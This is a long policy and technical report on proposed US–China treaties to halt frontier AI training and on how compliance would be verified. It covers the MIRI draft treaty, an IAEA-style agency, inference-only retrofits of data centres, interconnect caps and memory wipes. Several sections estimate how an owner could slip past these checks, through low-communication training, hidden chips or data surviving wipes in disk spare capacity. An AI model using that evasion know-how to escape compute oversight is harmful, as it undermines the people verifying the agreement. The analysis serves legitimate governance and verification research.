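Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" leave the boundary of the banned research open to interpretation. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. The draft treaty assigns a division of the technical body to interpret and update the boundary, much as US officials decide which nuclear research is secret. Researchers could ask the division about their work, but the draft gives no principle for deciding. Scher's later paper is about verification and deliberately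 leaves open which research to ban.

To verify compliance, the authors rely on the small number of people involved. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. Scher lists 28 possible verification measures and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising against secret projects. For known organisations, AI systems could review code and flag only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets.

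Scher is uncertain whether all this would work. The hardest problem is a secret data centre, especially once AI systems can do research without human experts who might reveal it. Scher also warns that governments could use some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### Who sets the limits and responds to violations

Two bodies would run the treaty. The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once.

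The draft treaty gives a few officials a lot of power. In an urgent case, the Director-General could immediately change the FLOP limits, the cluster size or the definition of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other member states could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

The authors argue that a small Council can react quickly and that the United States and China would dominate any agreement anyway. They add that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could control ASI, which would be a far greater concentration of power. That is a reasonable reply to worries about dictatorship, but it gives smaller countries little reason to accept rules they can't vote on.

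The vetoes stop the technical body from abusing its powers, but they also let either rival block a lower limit when algorithms improve.

A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could order a challenge inspection, and the host would then have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions.

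Challenge inspections need consensus too, so the United States or China could refuse one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no such right, although Scher notes that nobody has ever used its challenge inspections. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting the two countries run their own verification efforts, with access to all of the technical body's information.

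As a last resort, Article XII would let any member go beyond sanctions and sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force. That member would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate. These measures could also target countries outside the treaty. Members wouldn't have to take part, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures", according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

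### Would states join?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They believe this would change if leaders understood the danger. Abecassis, a co-author, compares the treaty to a defensive military coalition and points to former enemies who formed such a coalition against an urgent common threat. Barnett adds that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

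The main incentive for other countries to join would be access to chips. Members could buy and operate AI chips under supervision, while the treaty would set a presumption against sales to non-members. This would put strong pressure on countries that import their chips, but much less on any that could make their own.

The authors also outline a gradual route to the full treaty. The United States and China could begin with joint declarations, then exchange confidential information about data centres and notify each other of large training runs. They would agree to binding limits only after testing ways to verify them.

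Keeping states in the treaty could be as difficult as getting them to join. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The authors acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. It is hard to see who could enforce the withdrawal terms against the United States or China. The authors mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but left them out of the draft.

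### Belfield's alternative: permits and an agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that frontier training continue under supervision. Its threshold of 10^26 FLOP would rise over time so that it only ever covered a few models. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twenty times MIRI's limit and a fifth of this threshold.

National regulators would start by requiring a risk assessment before each frontier training run. Later they could require pre-approval, as they do for rocket launches, and refuse any run whose risks did not seem low enough. The largest data centres would give auditors detailed but anonymised usage reports, and inspectors could check that nobody had tampered with the chips. Regulators could also decide whether to allow a model's release.

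An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set common standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would support it, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the atomic agency. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that didn't comply with the agency's standards. Chips go out of date quickly, so importing countries would have a continuing reason to comply.

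Belfield accepts that this would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less compute. It could also look unfair to countries without access and antagonise China, which Belfield expects to remain outside the agency.

China's absence is a bigger problem now than in 2024, because Huawei already ships enough chips for training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Without China as a member, an agency could supervise training in allied countries but couldn't reassure them about their main competitor.

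### What a verifier must establish

To enforce a ban on training runs above a set size, inspectors have to establish that nobody has exceeded the limit. Any run above it violates the ban unless the developer has an exemption, so inspectors don't have to decide whether the model is dangerous or whether its developer meant well.

A permit system requires the same search for unreported runs. The verifier must also match each large run to a permit and confirm that the developer used the approved code, data and amount of compute. Before granting a permit, someone has to judge whether the run is safe enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably.

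Violations are also harder to recognise under a permit system, because a training run on thousands of chips may be legal. But developers that want approval have a reason to come forward, and the regulator learns a great deal about their plans from their applications.

The size of the limit may matter more than the choice between a ban and a permit. Under the earlier assumptions, a 100-day run at MIRI's limit takes about 290 H100s, compared with 29,000 at Belfield's threshold. Verifiers of MIRI's ban would therefore have to find clusters a hundred times smaller than under Belfield's system. They would also have to run a permit system for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and for any projects exempted from the ban.

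## Converting data centres to inference only: the AI 2040 plan

MIRI's draft treaty would require inspectors to measure training runs and approve some of them in advance. The AI Futures Project would start with a cruder rule that bans training new models but lets everyone keep running existing ones. Each country would alter the other's data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. Researchers call this an inference-only retrofit.

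The proposal comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, and they hold it off until 2040. The group recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the authors' estimates of its likelihood range from 3% to 15%.

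As Hamamoto summarises the scenario, the first year of the deal is deliberately simple. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their big purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, but inference continues while the two countries fit each other's data centres with devices that verify the pause. Research and development starts again in 2030 under new rules, so the retrofit matters most in the period before anyone can check training itself.

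### One data centre's conversion

A hypothetical American data centre with 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks would have 72,000 chips. If the work divided perfectly among them, the site could repeat Beam's pretraining in about two days. Chinese inspectors would have to make sure that it only serves customers.

The owner first declares the site, listing its racks and chips and mapping every cable that leaves them. Inspectors walk through the building to check the declaration. The later steps depend on this map because a single unlisted cable could carry traffic past the monitoring devices.

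Technicians then remove the backend network. In a site built like Meta's, this cuts each chip's bandwidth outside its rack by four-fifths, which rules out ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors can see that the cables are gone, so they don't have to trust any device for this step. A single rack could still train on its own, but it would need about five years to repeat Beam's pretraining.

Customers still need the frontend, but it could also carry training traffic, so installers fit a device that caps each rack's traffic at a rate suited to text. With a cap of, say, 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need more than 22 hours to send the corrections that each group of chips in the Llama example exchanged every 6.2 seconds. Newer training methods send far less data, and the next section covers how well a cap works against them.

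Network taps go onto the remaining cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps that compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the information entering and leaving the cluster. The owner keeps the traffic itself, but if they alter it later, it will no longer match the hash. This prevents the owner from giving inspectors a false account of the site's work.

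The racks can now receive approved models and the code for running them, both from a list the two governments agree on. The site keeps copies in a storage bank outside the racks. In one version of the plan, the racks have no disks and can load large files only from this bank. This should keep out new models, including any trained elsewhere and brought here to run on a large scale.

Inspectors also need evidence that the racks run the approved software. They have a separate server run the approved model on a random sample of recorded inputs and compare its answers with those that left the site. If a rack had done other work and sent out the results, the answers wouldn't match.

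At regular intervals, operators erase each rack's memory, prove that they have done so and reload the approved software. This destroys any undeclared model or training state that has built up since the last wipe. Wipes are useful mainly because recomputation may miss some hidden data leaving a rack.

#### Who has to trust each device

Each country retrofits the other's sites, so owners end up with a rival's equipment on their cables. Both countries have reason to fear most of this equipment.

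| Part of the retrofit | What inspectors need to know | What the owner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend limiter | It never passes more than its cap | It doesn't copy traffic, and nobody can use it to cut off the site |
| Network taps | No cable bypasses them, and the hashes are genuine | They give inspectors hashes and not the traffic |
| Storage bank | It holds only approved models and code | Nobody can steal the models |
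| Recomputation server | It really runs the approved model | It can't leak customers' prompts or trade secrets |
| Memory wipe | No usable part of the memory escapes | The wipe doesn't expose the model or damage the hardware |

The recomputation server is the most sensitive of these because it handles readable prompts. Under Plan A, only the inspectors need to trust its calculations, so the owner needs some other protection against leaks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one option, doing this work in an air-gapped environment with no connection to outside networks.

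*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes the same approach. Inspectors hold only hashes until they issue a challenge. The owner then feeds the matching records into the secure environment, which releases a finding in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. The only components that both countries need to trust are simple analogue parts that either side can inspect. This is much of the appeal of retrofits, although both sides still have to be satisfied with the room itself.

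### What customers would lose

People who use a chatbot for text would probably notice little at first. Others would lose more:

- Customers could no longer train models at the site or fine-tune existing ones. A hospital that wanted to adapt an approved model to its own records would have to wait for the pause to end.
- Models would stop improving through training. That includes training to fix a dangerous flaw, unless the two governments made an exception and added the corrected version to the list.
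- Video would be difficult. A high-definition stream takes roughly 0.6 megabytes a second, so a cap of 10 megabytes would allow about 16 streams for all of a rack's users. Agents that watch a computer screen need a lot of incoming data as well.
- Providers sometimes move a model's working notes on a long conversation from one rack to another. They would have to rewrite their software to keep each conversation on one rack, and a model too big for a rack would be hard to serve at all.
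- Racks can't serve anyone during a wipe. If a wipe took an hour and inspectors required one a day, the site would lose about 4% of its capacity.

Scientists who rent the same chips for weather models or physics simulations would also need an approved program or another data centre. These restrictions would be far less disruptive than switching the site off, which is the obvious alternative if nobody can verify what its chips are running.

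### Why not wait for better chips?

Chips with built-in guarantees could do the same job with less disruption. Many recent AI chips already have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that encrypts the data it processes and can issue a signed statement about the code it runs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that this statement can prove the code has not been tampered with and the expected model is loaded. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building software that runs in these environments and gives outsiders only a yes or no answer, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

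FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a more ambitious idea. A secure processor in a tamper-resistant case would sit beside the AI chip, check each job against agreed rules and block any that broke them. Governments could update the rules without replacing the chip.

One reason to retrofit anyway is that new chips would take time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that governments might have sturdier on-chip features after about two years of work on verification. Factories would then have to produce the new chips, and owners would have to install them. Until then, a pause would have to deal with existing chips.

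Trust is probably the harder problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that trusted execution environments depend on the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the encryption keys. China would therefore have to trust Nvidia's word about what American data centres were doing, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Free Times recounts that the Chinese authorities rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. They are unlikely to accept such assurances easily. With taps, each country can build its own equipment or take apart a sample of the other's.

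Current trusted execution environments have technical limits too. They offer little protection against a skilled attacker with physical access, which the suspected attacker in a treaty has as the owner of the data centre. They are also typically impractical for the largest models, whose parameters take up several terabytes.

#### The case for building them anyway

Over a longer period, on-chip methods look much better. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project's own scenario has the world's compute reaching 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, about 4,000 times today's total. Nearly all the compute that Plan A would eventually have to govern will therefore come from chips that nobody has made yet, and manufacturers could build the guarantees into them from the start.

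A guarantee on the chip also moves with the chip, while a tap protects only the building where it is installed. An on-chip check could also allow approved training at full speed, which isn't possible on a rack without a backend network.

Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a blunter version, which more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026. For perhaps ten years, factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train models. The new chips would restrict the specific operations that training needs, whereas Nvidia's H20 was mainly just slower at arithmetic. Manufacturers could also set the new chips to run only approved models. The proposal relies on the small number of companies that control the chip supply chain. Old chips could still train models, so an immediate pause would require retrofitting them or shutting them down.

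The two approaches seem complementary. Retrofits could cover existing chips for a few years while engineers from both countries worked out an on-chip design that each side could accept. The approaches compete mainly for money, because the field is small and engineers working on taps are not available to work on chips.

### Inference checks first, verified training later

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, points out that *AI 2040* recommends inference-only checks first and verified training afterwards. Lui adds that interest in this order is growing among verification researchers. Verified training means checking that a training run follows agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

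The order makes technical sense because answers are easier to recheck than training. To recheck an answer, an inspector needs the approved model, the customer's input and a short computation. Even a million tokens of input fit into about 2 megabytes. To recheck one step of training, the inspector needs the complete state of the run at that step. At 16 bytes per parameter, a common figure, this state takes up about 6.5 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. That is about three million times the size of the million-token input, and the state changes with every step.

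The two governments could also agree more easily on what to permit under an inference-only pause. They would need a list of existing models, whereas verified training would require them to decide which code, data and amounts of compute are safe. The pause could start while they were still negotiating those rules for training.

On 1 December 2026, Lui published a warning against putting all or most of the field's technical and political bets on inference-only checks. Lui considers training verification arguably more demanding, but notes that it would let some training continue. Lui doesn't call inference-only checks useless, propose stopping work on them, or want the field to rush into training verification.

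This caution is reasonable because an inference-only retrofit is useful mainly to governments that have decided to stop training altogether, and few politicians have asked for that. A FLOP cap, a permit system or a limit on the share of compute that goes to research would leave some training legal, which inspectors would have to check. If the retrofit is the only verification method that is ready, governments that want a milder agreement will have no way to verify it.

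The scenario's timetable is another problem. If research restarts in 2030, about a year after the deal, someone has to be able to verify training by then. Otherwise governments must either extend a pause they expected to be short or let training resume with weaker checks. Total research transparency, one of Plan A's main principles, would help because rival laboratories could see how each frontier model was trained, but someone would still have to confirm that the published account matches what the chips did.

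The order matters less the more equipment the two jobs share. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says that some verification tools are general-purpose while others suit only one claim. Taps, secure evaluation rooms and recomputation could all help with verified training. Traffic caps and frequent memory wipes would hinder it, and a site that had lost its backend network would need a new one. Spending on the shared equipment first would address much of Lui's concern without giving up the early pause.

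### Reinforcement learning and research by approved models

An inference-only rule still permits most of the work in reinforcement learning, as Beam's figures showed. A secret site that updated a model could therefore get several times its own computing power from declared data centres, if they could run the model's latest version and return the results.

Plan A's other checks are meant to prevent this. A model undergoing reinforcement learning keeps changing, so it would never be on the approved list, and recomputation should show that its answers don't come from an approved model. Protection against reinforcement learning therefore depends on how well these checks can identify which model is running. Removing cables hinders reinforcement learning much less than pretraining, because only text has to leave the racks.

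Even with perfect checks, approved models could still be used for AI research, because an AI agent that designs a better training algorithm is doing inference, just like one that fills in a tax return. The owner of a fully compliant data centre could run thousands of research agents throughout the pause. The models available in 2029 will presumably be much more useful for this than today's.

The agents couldn't test their ideas at scale without breaking the rules. But untested ideas would add to the software overhang discussed earlier, and any hidden project could use the good ones immediately.

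In principle, inspectors could forbid this kind of work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a platform that could limit approved models to permitted uses. Enforcing those limits would require a person or an AI system to judge what customers are asking for. Under Plan A, inference is supposed to stay private even though research becomes public, and it is hard to see how the governments could keep it private while screening every conversation for AI research.

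In the long argument that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one reader objected that limits on large data centres do nothing to stop researchers from finding and publishing a much more efficient algorithm, perhaps one that could run a superhuman system on modest hardware. This reader wanted legal restrictions on sharing such discoveries, with penalties, and preferred to ban AI research outright.

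Another participant called the objection overstated, because Plan A includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. An author of the plan was open to harsher rules given enough political will, but worried that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. Secrecy would also leave a risk from the governments themselves, since American and Chinese officials could both learn of a very efficient algorithm while monitoring each other's laboratories, and either government could then run it in secret.

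Much of this disagreement is about how far algorithmic progress depends on large experiments. One commenter estimated that about 90% of it does. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in two leading models needed only a handful of chips, which suggests a weaker dependence. Both could be right if the innovations that need large experiments bring most of the gains. In that case, stopping large-scale training would also stop most algorithmic progress. Otherwise, an inference-only pause would still slow the arrival of larger models, but algorithmic research would continue without them.

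The AI 2040 plan favours progress from bigger training runs over progress from better algorithms, because nobody can take back an idea once it has leaked. Another supporter of a slowdown suggested restricting the supply of compute much more heavily and accepting that algorithms will improve. That might be easier to enforce, and it would leave fewer chips to misuse if the agreement collapsed.

### How much of the equipment exists

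Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has been prototyping the tap-and-recomputation approach and has graded the 17 engineering tasks the approach requires. According to *Fides*, an open-source software project built around the same plan, Amodo rated 4 tasks as active, 6 as not started, 7 as not on track and 1, memory wipes, as uncertain. These counts add up to 18, so one of them is probably off by one, but either way most of the work has not begun or is behind.

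*Fides* gives the status of about half of the items:

| Work needed | Amodo's grade |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for recomputation | Active |
| Workarounds for answers that vary slightly between runs | Active |
| New types of tap and bandwidth limits | Not started |
| Inference software that gives identical results every time | Not started |
| Reproducing network traffic | Not started |
| Security of the recomputation server | Not on track |
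| Reporting of verification results | Not on track |
| Devices that detect hidden signals leaving the site | Not on track |
| Memory wipes | Uncertain |

Six of the 17 items are entirely physical, including tap installation, shielding and site security. *Fides* covers several of the others in software, with a working version of the hashing and the audit log. Because it simulates chip activity, it shows that the logic works but not that a real data centre could use it.

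Taps raise basic engineering questions. Data centres send much of their traffic as light through optical fibre, and a tap would divert part of that light. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves unresolved whether the weakened signal would need amplifying and how to handle links that spread their data over several fibres. Manufacturers would also have to make enough fast, secure taps in time. If each tray of chips at the imaginary site above kept one frontend cable, installers would have 18,000 cables to deal with in a single building.

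Cankaya called for the first pilot to demonstrate an inference-only retrofit. Two projects have since started work on parts of such a demonstration. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system, with taps, on a rack of Nvidia H200s, and is working separately on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes. Lucid runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan there, tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures.

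Lucid's arrangement is especially valuable because a company that tests its own security device has an incentive to test it leniently. Still, both projects involve only a few racks at cooperative sites, so neither tests whether a hostile owner would let foreign technicians work on thousands of cables, or how long the job would take. As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have demonstrated the whole sequence on a single rack.

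AI 2040 calls for something like Plan A well before the scenario's date of 2029, since it is unclear how much time remains. If governments agreed to a pause now, they could not use the retrofit. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. When the data centres could turn back on would then depend on verification tools. AI companies earn billions of dollars from their existing models, so even a few months' wait for working equipment would be extremely expensive.

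## Limiting traffic between racks and wiping memory

Two parts of the retrofit, the cap on each rack's traffic (an interconnect limit) and the memory wipes, work without anyone reading that traffic. Researchers have tried both, but only on small systems so far.

### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two servers connected by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Each server had two of Nvidia's older A100 chips. A small monitoring program recorded the traffic every 15 seconds while the servers ran different jobs.

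| Job | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models (8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters) | 2–3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training of the larger one | Almost none, with spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Answering text requests with a 70-billion-parameter model | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating images, one request every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Generating five-second videos | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

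One of the paper's charts shows ordinary training at closer to 1 GB/s, which is still 100,000 times the traffic for text. The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the text requests were a light load compared with a commercial service's.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s. Their monitor raises an alert if traffic stays above that rate or if more than 2 GB crosses the link in an hour. Enforcing the same limit as a hard cap would make ordinary training impractical. The baseline run moved more than 10 terabytes between the nodes, which would take about 116 days at 1 MB/s.

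The low-communication run used a method called DiLoCo, in which the nodes synchronised only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected the run easily, because spikes of hundreds of megabytes a second are nothing like text traffic.

However, this run tested only detection, since nothing throttled it. At 1 MB/s, 100 GB would take only 28 hours to send. Newer versions of DiLoCo also spread their exchanges over time, which lowers the peaks in traffic. Total volume is therefore a better signal than peaks, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin found alerts based on volume more reliable.

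They say they are fairly confident in their conclusions but less so in the details. The tests used only four chips, far fewer than a production cluster, and the models were small. The tests also left out much of what AI chips do in practice, such as research experiments and weather simulation.

### From four chips to a rack

Sarbakysh and Moskvin work through the numbers for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. With two bytes for each parameter's correction and ten seconds per training step:

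- 671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 TB per step in each direction
- 1.34 TB ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 134 GB/s in each direction

For inference, they assume that each chip handles 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token. A node of 72 chips then needs:

- 10,000 × 72 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

Training needs roughly 90,000 times as much bandwidth as inference. The proposed limit suited four old chips, but it would be too low for a busy modern rack, where inference needs 1.4 MB/s.

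Inference traffic grows as chips get faster, which makes old limits obsolete. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart suggested a cap of 125 kB/s for a group of 128 H100s. That cap would carry less than a tenth of the text that 72 newer chips can handle. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a much higher limit of 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) per rack, to leave room for customers who send many images.

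The 10 MB/s cap in the earlier data centre example lies between these figures. At one byte per parameter, a full update to a trillion-parameter model is one terabyte, which would take 100,000 seconds, or almost 28 hours, to leave the rack under that cap. If a training step otherwise took ten seconds, exchanging a full update after every step would make training about 10,000 times slower.

### How low-communication training narrows the gap

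Nobody has to exchange a full update after every step, though. In DiLoCo, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and trains it alone for a set number of steps. The groups then compare the parameters they started with, θ_start, with the ones they ended up with, θ_end, and average the differences:

Δ = average of (θ_start − θ_end) over all groups

A second optimisation step applies this average to the shared model, and every group continues training from the updated model. Synchronising every 100 steps instead of every step cuts traffic by a factor of 100. The copies diverge between synchronisations, which somewhat reduces the model's quality.

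Compression reduces the traffic further. SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), sends only the largest changes and rounds them very coarsely. Each group stores what it left out and adds it to later updates, so the smaller changes aren't permanently lost.

In the largest published test of this approach, up to 20 groups trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, each using at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the groups synchronised every 30 steps and compressed their updates more than 146-fold. They communicated for about 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computation, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

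The resulting model was respectable by 2023 standards. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled, because the models differ in data and training recipes. Nobody trained the same 72-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way to measure how the savings affected its performance.

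#### A rough estimate of the slowdown

Covenant-72B's figures give a first idea of what a cap would do to a larger model. Suppose a trillion-parameter model fits in one rack, takes ten seconds per step and synchronises every 30 steps:

- 30 × 10 seconds = 5 minutes of computation per round
- 1 trillion parameters × 4 bytes ÷ 146 ≈ 27 GB per compressed update
- 27 GB ÷ 10 MB/s ≈ 46 minutes to send it

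Each round would take about 51 minutes instead of five. The table shows results for the other caps under the same assumptions.

| Cap per rack | Time to send a full 1 TB update | Time to send a compressed update | Slowdown with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 kB/s (Scher and Thiergart) | 93 days | 2.5 days | About 730 times |
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 12 days | 7.6 hours | About 90 times |
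| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 46 minutes | About 10 times |
| 125 MB/s (Lucid Computing) | 2.2 hours | 3.7 minutes | 1.7 times |

A tenfold slowdown is not much protection. The hypothetical site with 1,000 racks could have repeated Beam's pretraining in about two days, and at a tenth of the speed it would still need less than three weeks. Scher and Thiergart wanted training to take 100 times as long. If 1.5% of the world's chips escape the count, as the AI Futures Project's estimate implies, slowing the other 98.5% by a factor of about 66 would give the two groups equal training capacity, and beyond that point hidden chips would be the bigger problem.

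The estimate could easily be too low, because it counts only the time to send one update, and each group in Covenant-72B also downloaded every other group's update. Receiving 20 such updates through a 10 MB/s cap would take about 15 hours per round. But other published methods combine the updates centrally, so a cautious verifier would plan for something closer to the tenfold figure.

### What nobody knows about frontier scale

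By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the limit in MIRI's draft treaty and 1/200 of 10^26. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest internet-based runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest ordinary ones. Compute for internet-based runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI still doubts that internet-based projects will catch up this decade, mainly because it expects them to struggle to gather enough chips.

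That is less reassuring for a treaty than it sounds, because a state that wanted to cheat in its declared data centres would already have the chips, and its main problem would be bandwidth.

The largest technical uncertainty is how the number of copies affects training efficiency. Covenant-72B used at most 20 copies, while a big data centre could have thousands of racks, each training its own. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one copy to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If this pattern continued, training with 10,000 copies would need about six times the compute of ordinary training. With 1,000 copies it would need nearly four times as much, which would turn the tenfold slowdown into almost fortyfold. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds that far.

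Researchers are working to reduce this penalty. In *SPICE* (2026), each group exchanges fewer values with more partners, which limits the loss of quality as the number of groups grows.

Frontier companies also have reasons of their own to improve these methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, is mainly about keeping a training run going when chips fail. A central server collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, without waiting for the rest. The models performed about as well as those from standard training. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, splitting the run into 16 groups kept 86% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 40% for a single group. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

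#### Models too big for one rack

DiLoCo normally needs each group to hold a full copy of the model and its training state. A model too large for one rack has to be split across several, which is called pipeline parallelism, and the racks must then exchange intermediate results for every token they process.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cap of 125 kB/s would limit such a run to 12.5 tokens a second. Even if better compression made the run a hundred times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

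Pipeline training does work over faster connections. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-parameter model that 48 A100s in five American data centres trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The model has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its run used roughly 700 times less compute, stopping after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, or about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. The median upload speed was about 107 MB/s for each chip, whereas a 10 MB/s cap would apply to a whole rack.

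The protection therefore depends heavily on the size of the forbidden model. Lucid Computing estimates that its design, despite its loose cap, would make training at least 350 times slower for models ten times larger than today's frontier models. Much of that slowdown comes from a second restriction, a router that sends each request to a random rack so that racks can't easily pass work to one another in a fixed order. Lucid had not built the design or tested it against attacks when it published the estimate, and it acknowledges that the protection is weaker for models below frontier size. By the calculation in the table, the cap would hardly affect a trillion-parameter model that fits in one rack.

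#### Reinforcement learning and light fine-tuning

A cap is also weaker against training methods that inherently need little communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters.

Published work suggests that this is a serious gap. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that Epoch AI describes, more than 800 nodes across the internet generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, using about four times as much compute as the nodes that updated it. Nodes that generate attempts can often work with a version of the model that is two to five steps old.

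A cap on incoming data would still slow this down. At 10 MB/s, a rack would need 28 hours to receive a new version of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. But a small change to an existing model takes far less data, so the cap protects much better against new models than against modified ones.

### How a memory wipe works

Wiping a rack's memory limits how long the rack can accumulate training progress. In low-communication training, each rack sends out small updates while keeping a large, changing model in memory. After a wipe, the rack has only its approved software, and any unapproved model would have to be reloaded under the cap on traffic between racks.

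With a 10 MB/s cap and a wipe every 24 hours, a rack could receive at most 864 GB between wipes, so it would never finish loading the one-terabyte model, let alone train it. Coarser compression would shorten the transfer, so the interval between wipes would need some margin. With weekly wipes, the rack would have most of the week left for training after reloading the model. Frequent wipes are therefore much more valuable than occasional ones, which makes the speed of a wipe critical.

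The operator can't simply promise that the memory is empty. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test called a proof of secure erasure:

1. The inspector sends a short random number, from which the rack calculates a huge set of values and writes them over everything in its memory.
2. The inspector asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.
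3. A rack that kept something else in those locations would have to recalculate the missing values, which takes longer than the time allowed.

The inspector can work out the expected answers without storing the whole set. All the devices in the rack have to go through the test at the same time, because otherwise the operator could move data from one to another.

This takes a lot of calculation because some values are easy to recompute, so the test can't use them as proof that memory is full. In some trials, the machine had to calculate about 2,000 times as many values as it stored. Filling 130 gigabytes this way would have taken about 61 hours. Amodo reduced the time by dividing the memory into pieces and processing them in parallel.

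#### The first measurements

Amodo Design first wiped more than 1.9 of the 2 gigabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. It then measured speeds on server hardware with Nvidia's H200 and scaled the results up to the newer GB200. Wiping one GB200 tray without its disks would take about 43 minutes, and wiping a GB200 system with its disks would take about 24 hours. Amodo corrected its first published times because they left out part of the security requirement.

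Disks are slow because they can't sustain their advertised speed. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive was advertised at 4,000 MB/s, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged 160 MB/s. Filling it took an hour and 35 minutes, and a GB200 system has about 15 terabytes of disk.

It is less clear how much memory would survive a wipe. Amodo expects to get the unwipeable memory below one gigabyte with a stripped-down operating system. But by one outside reading of Amodo's inventory of the memory in a GB200, more than 100 terabytes would remain in a full rack. Most of this is spare capacity inside the disks, which a computer can't normally reach but a determined operator might. It could hold about 15 copies of the training state of Llama 3.1 405B, so wipes would achieve little until someone dealt with the disks.

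#### Faster wipes

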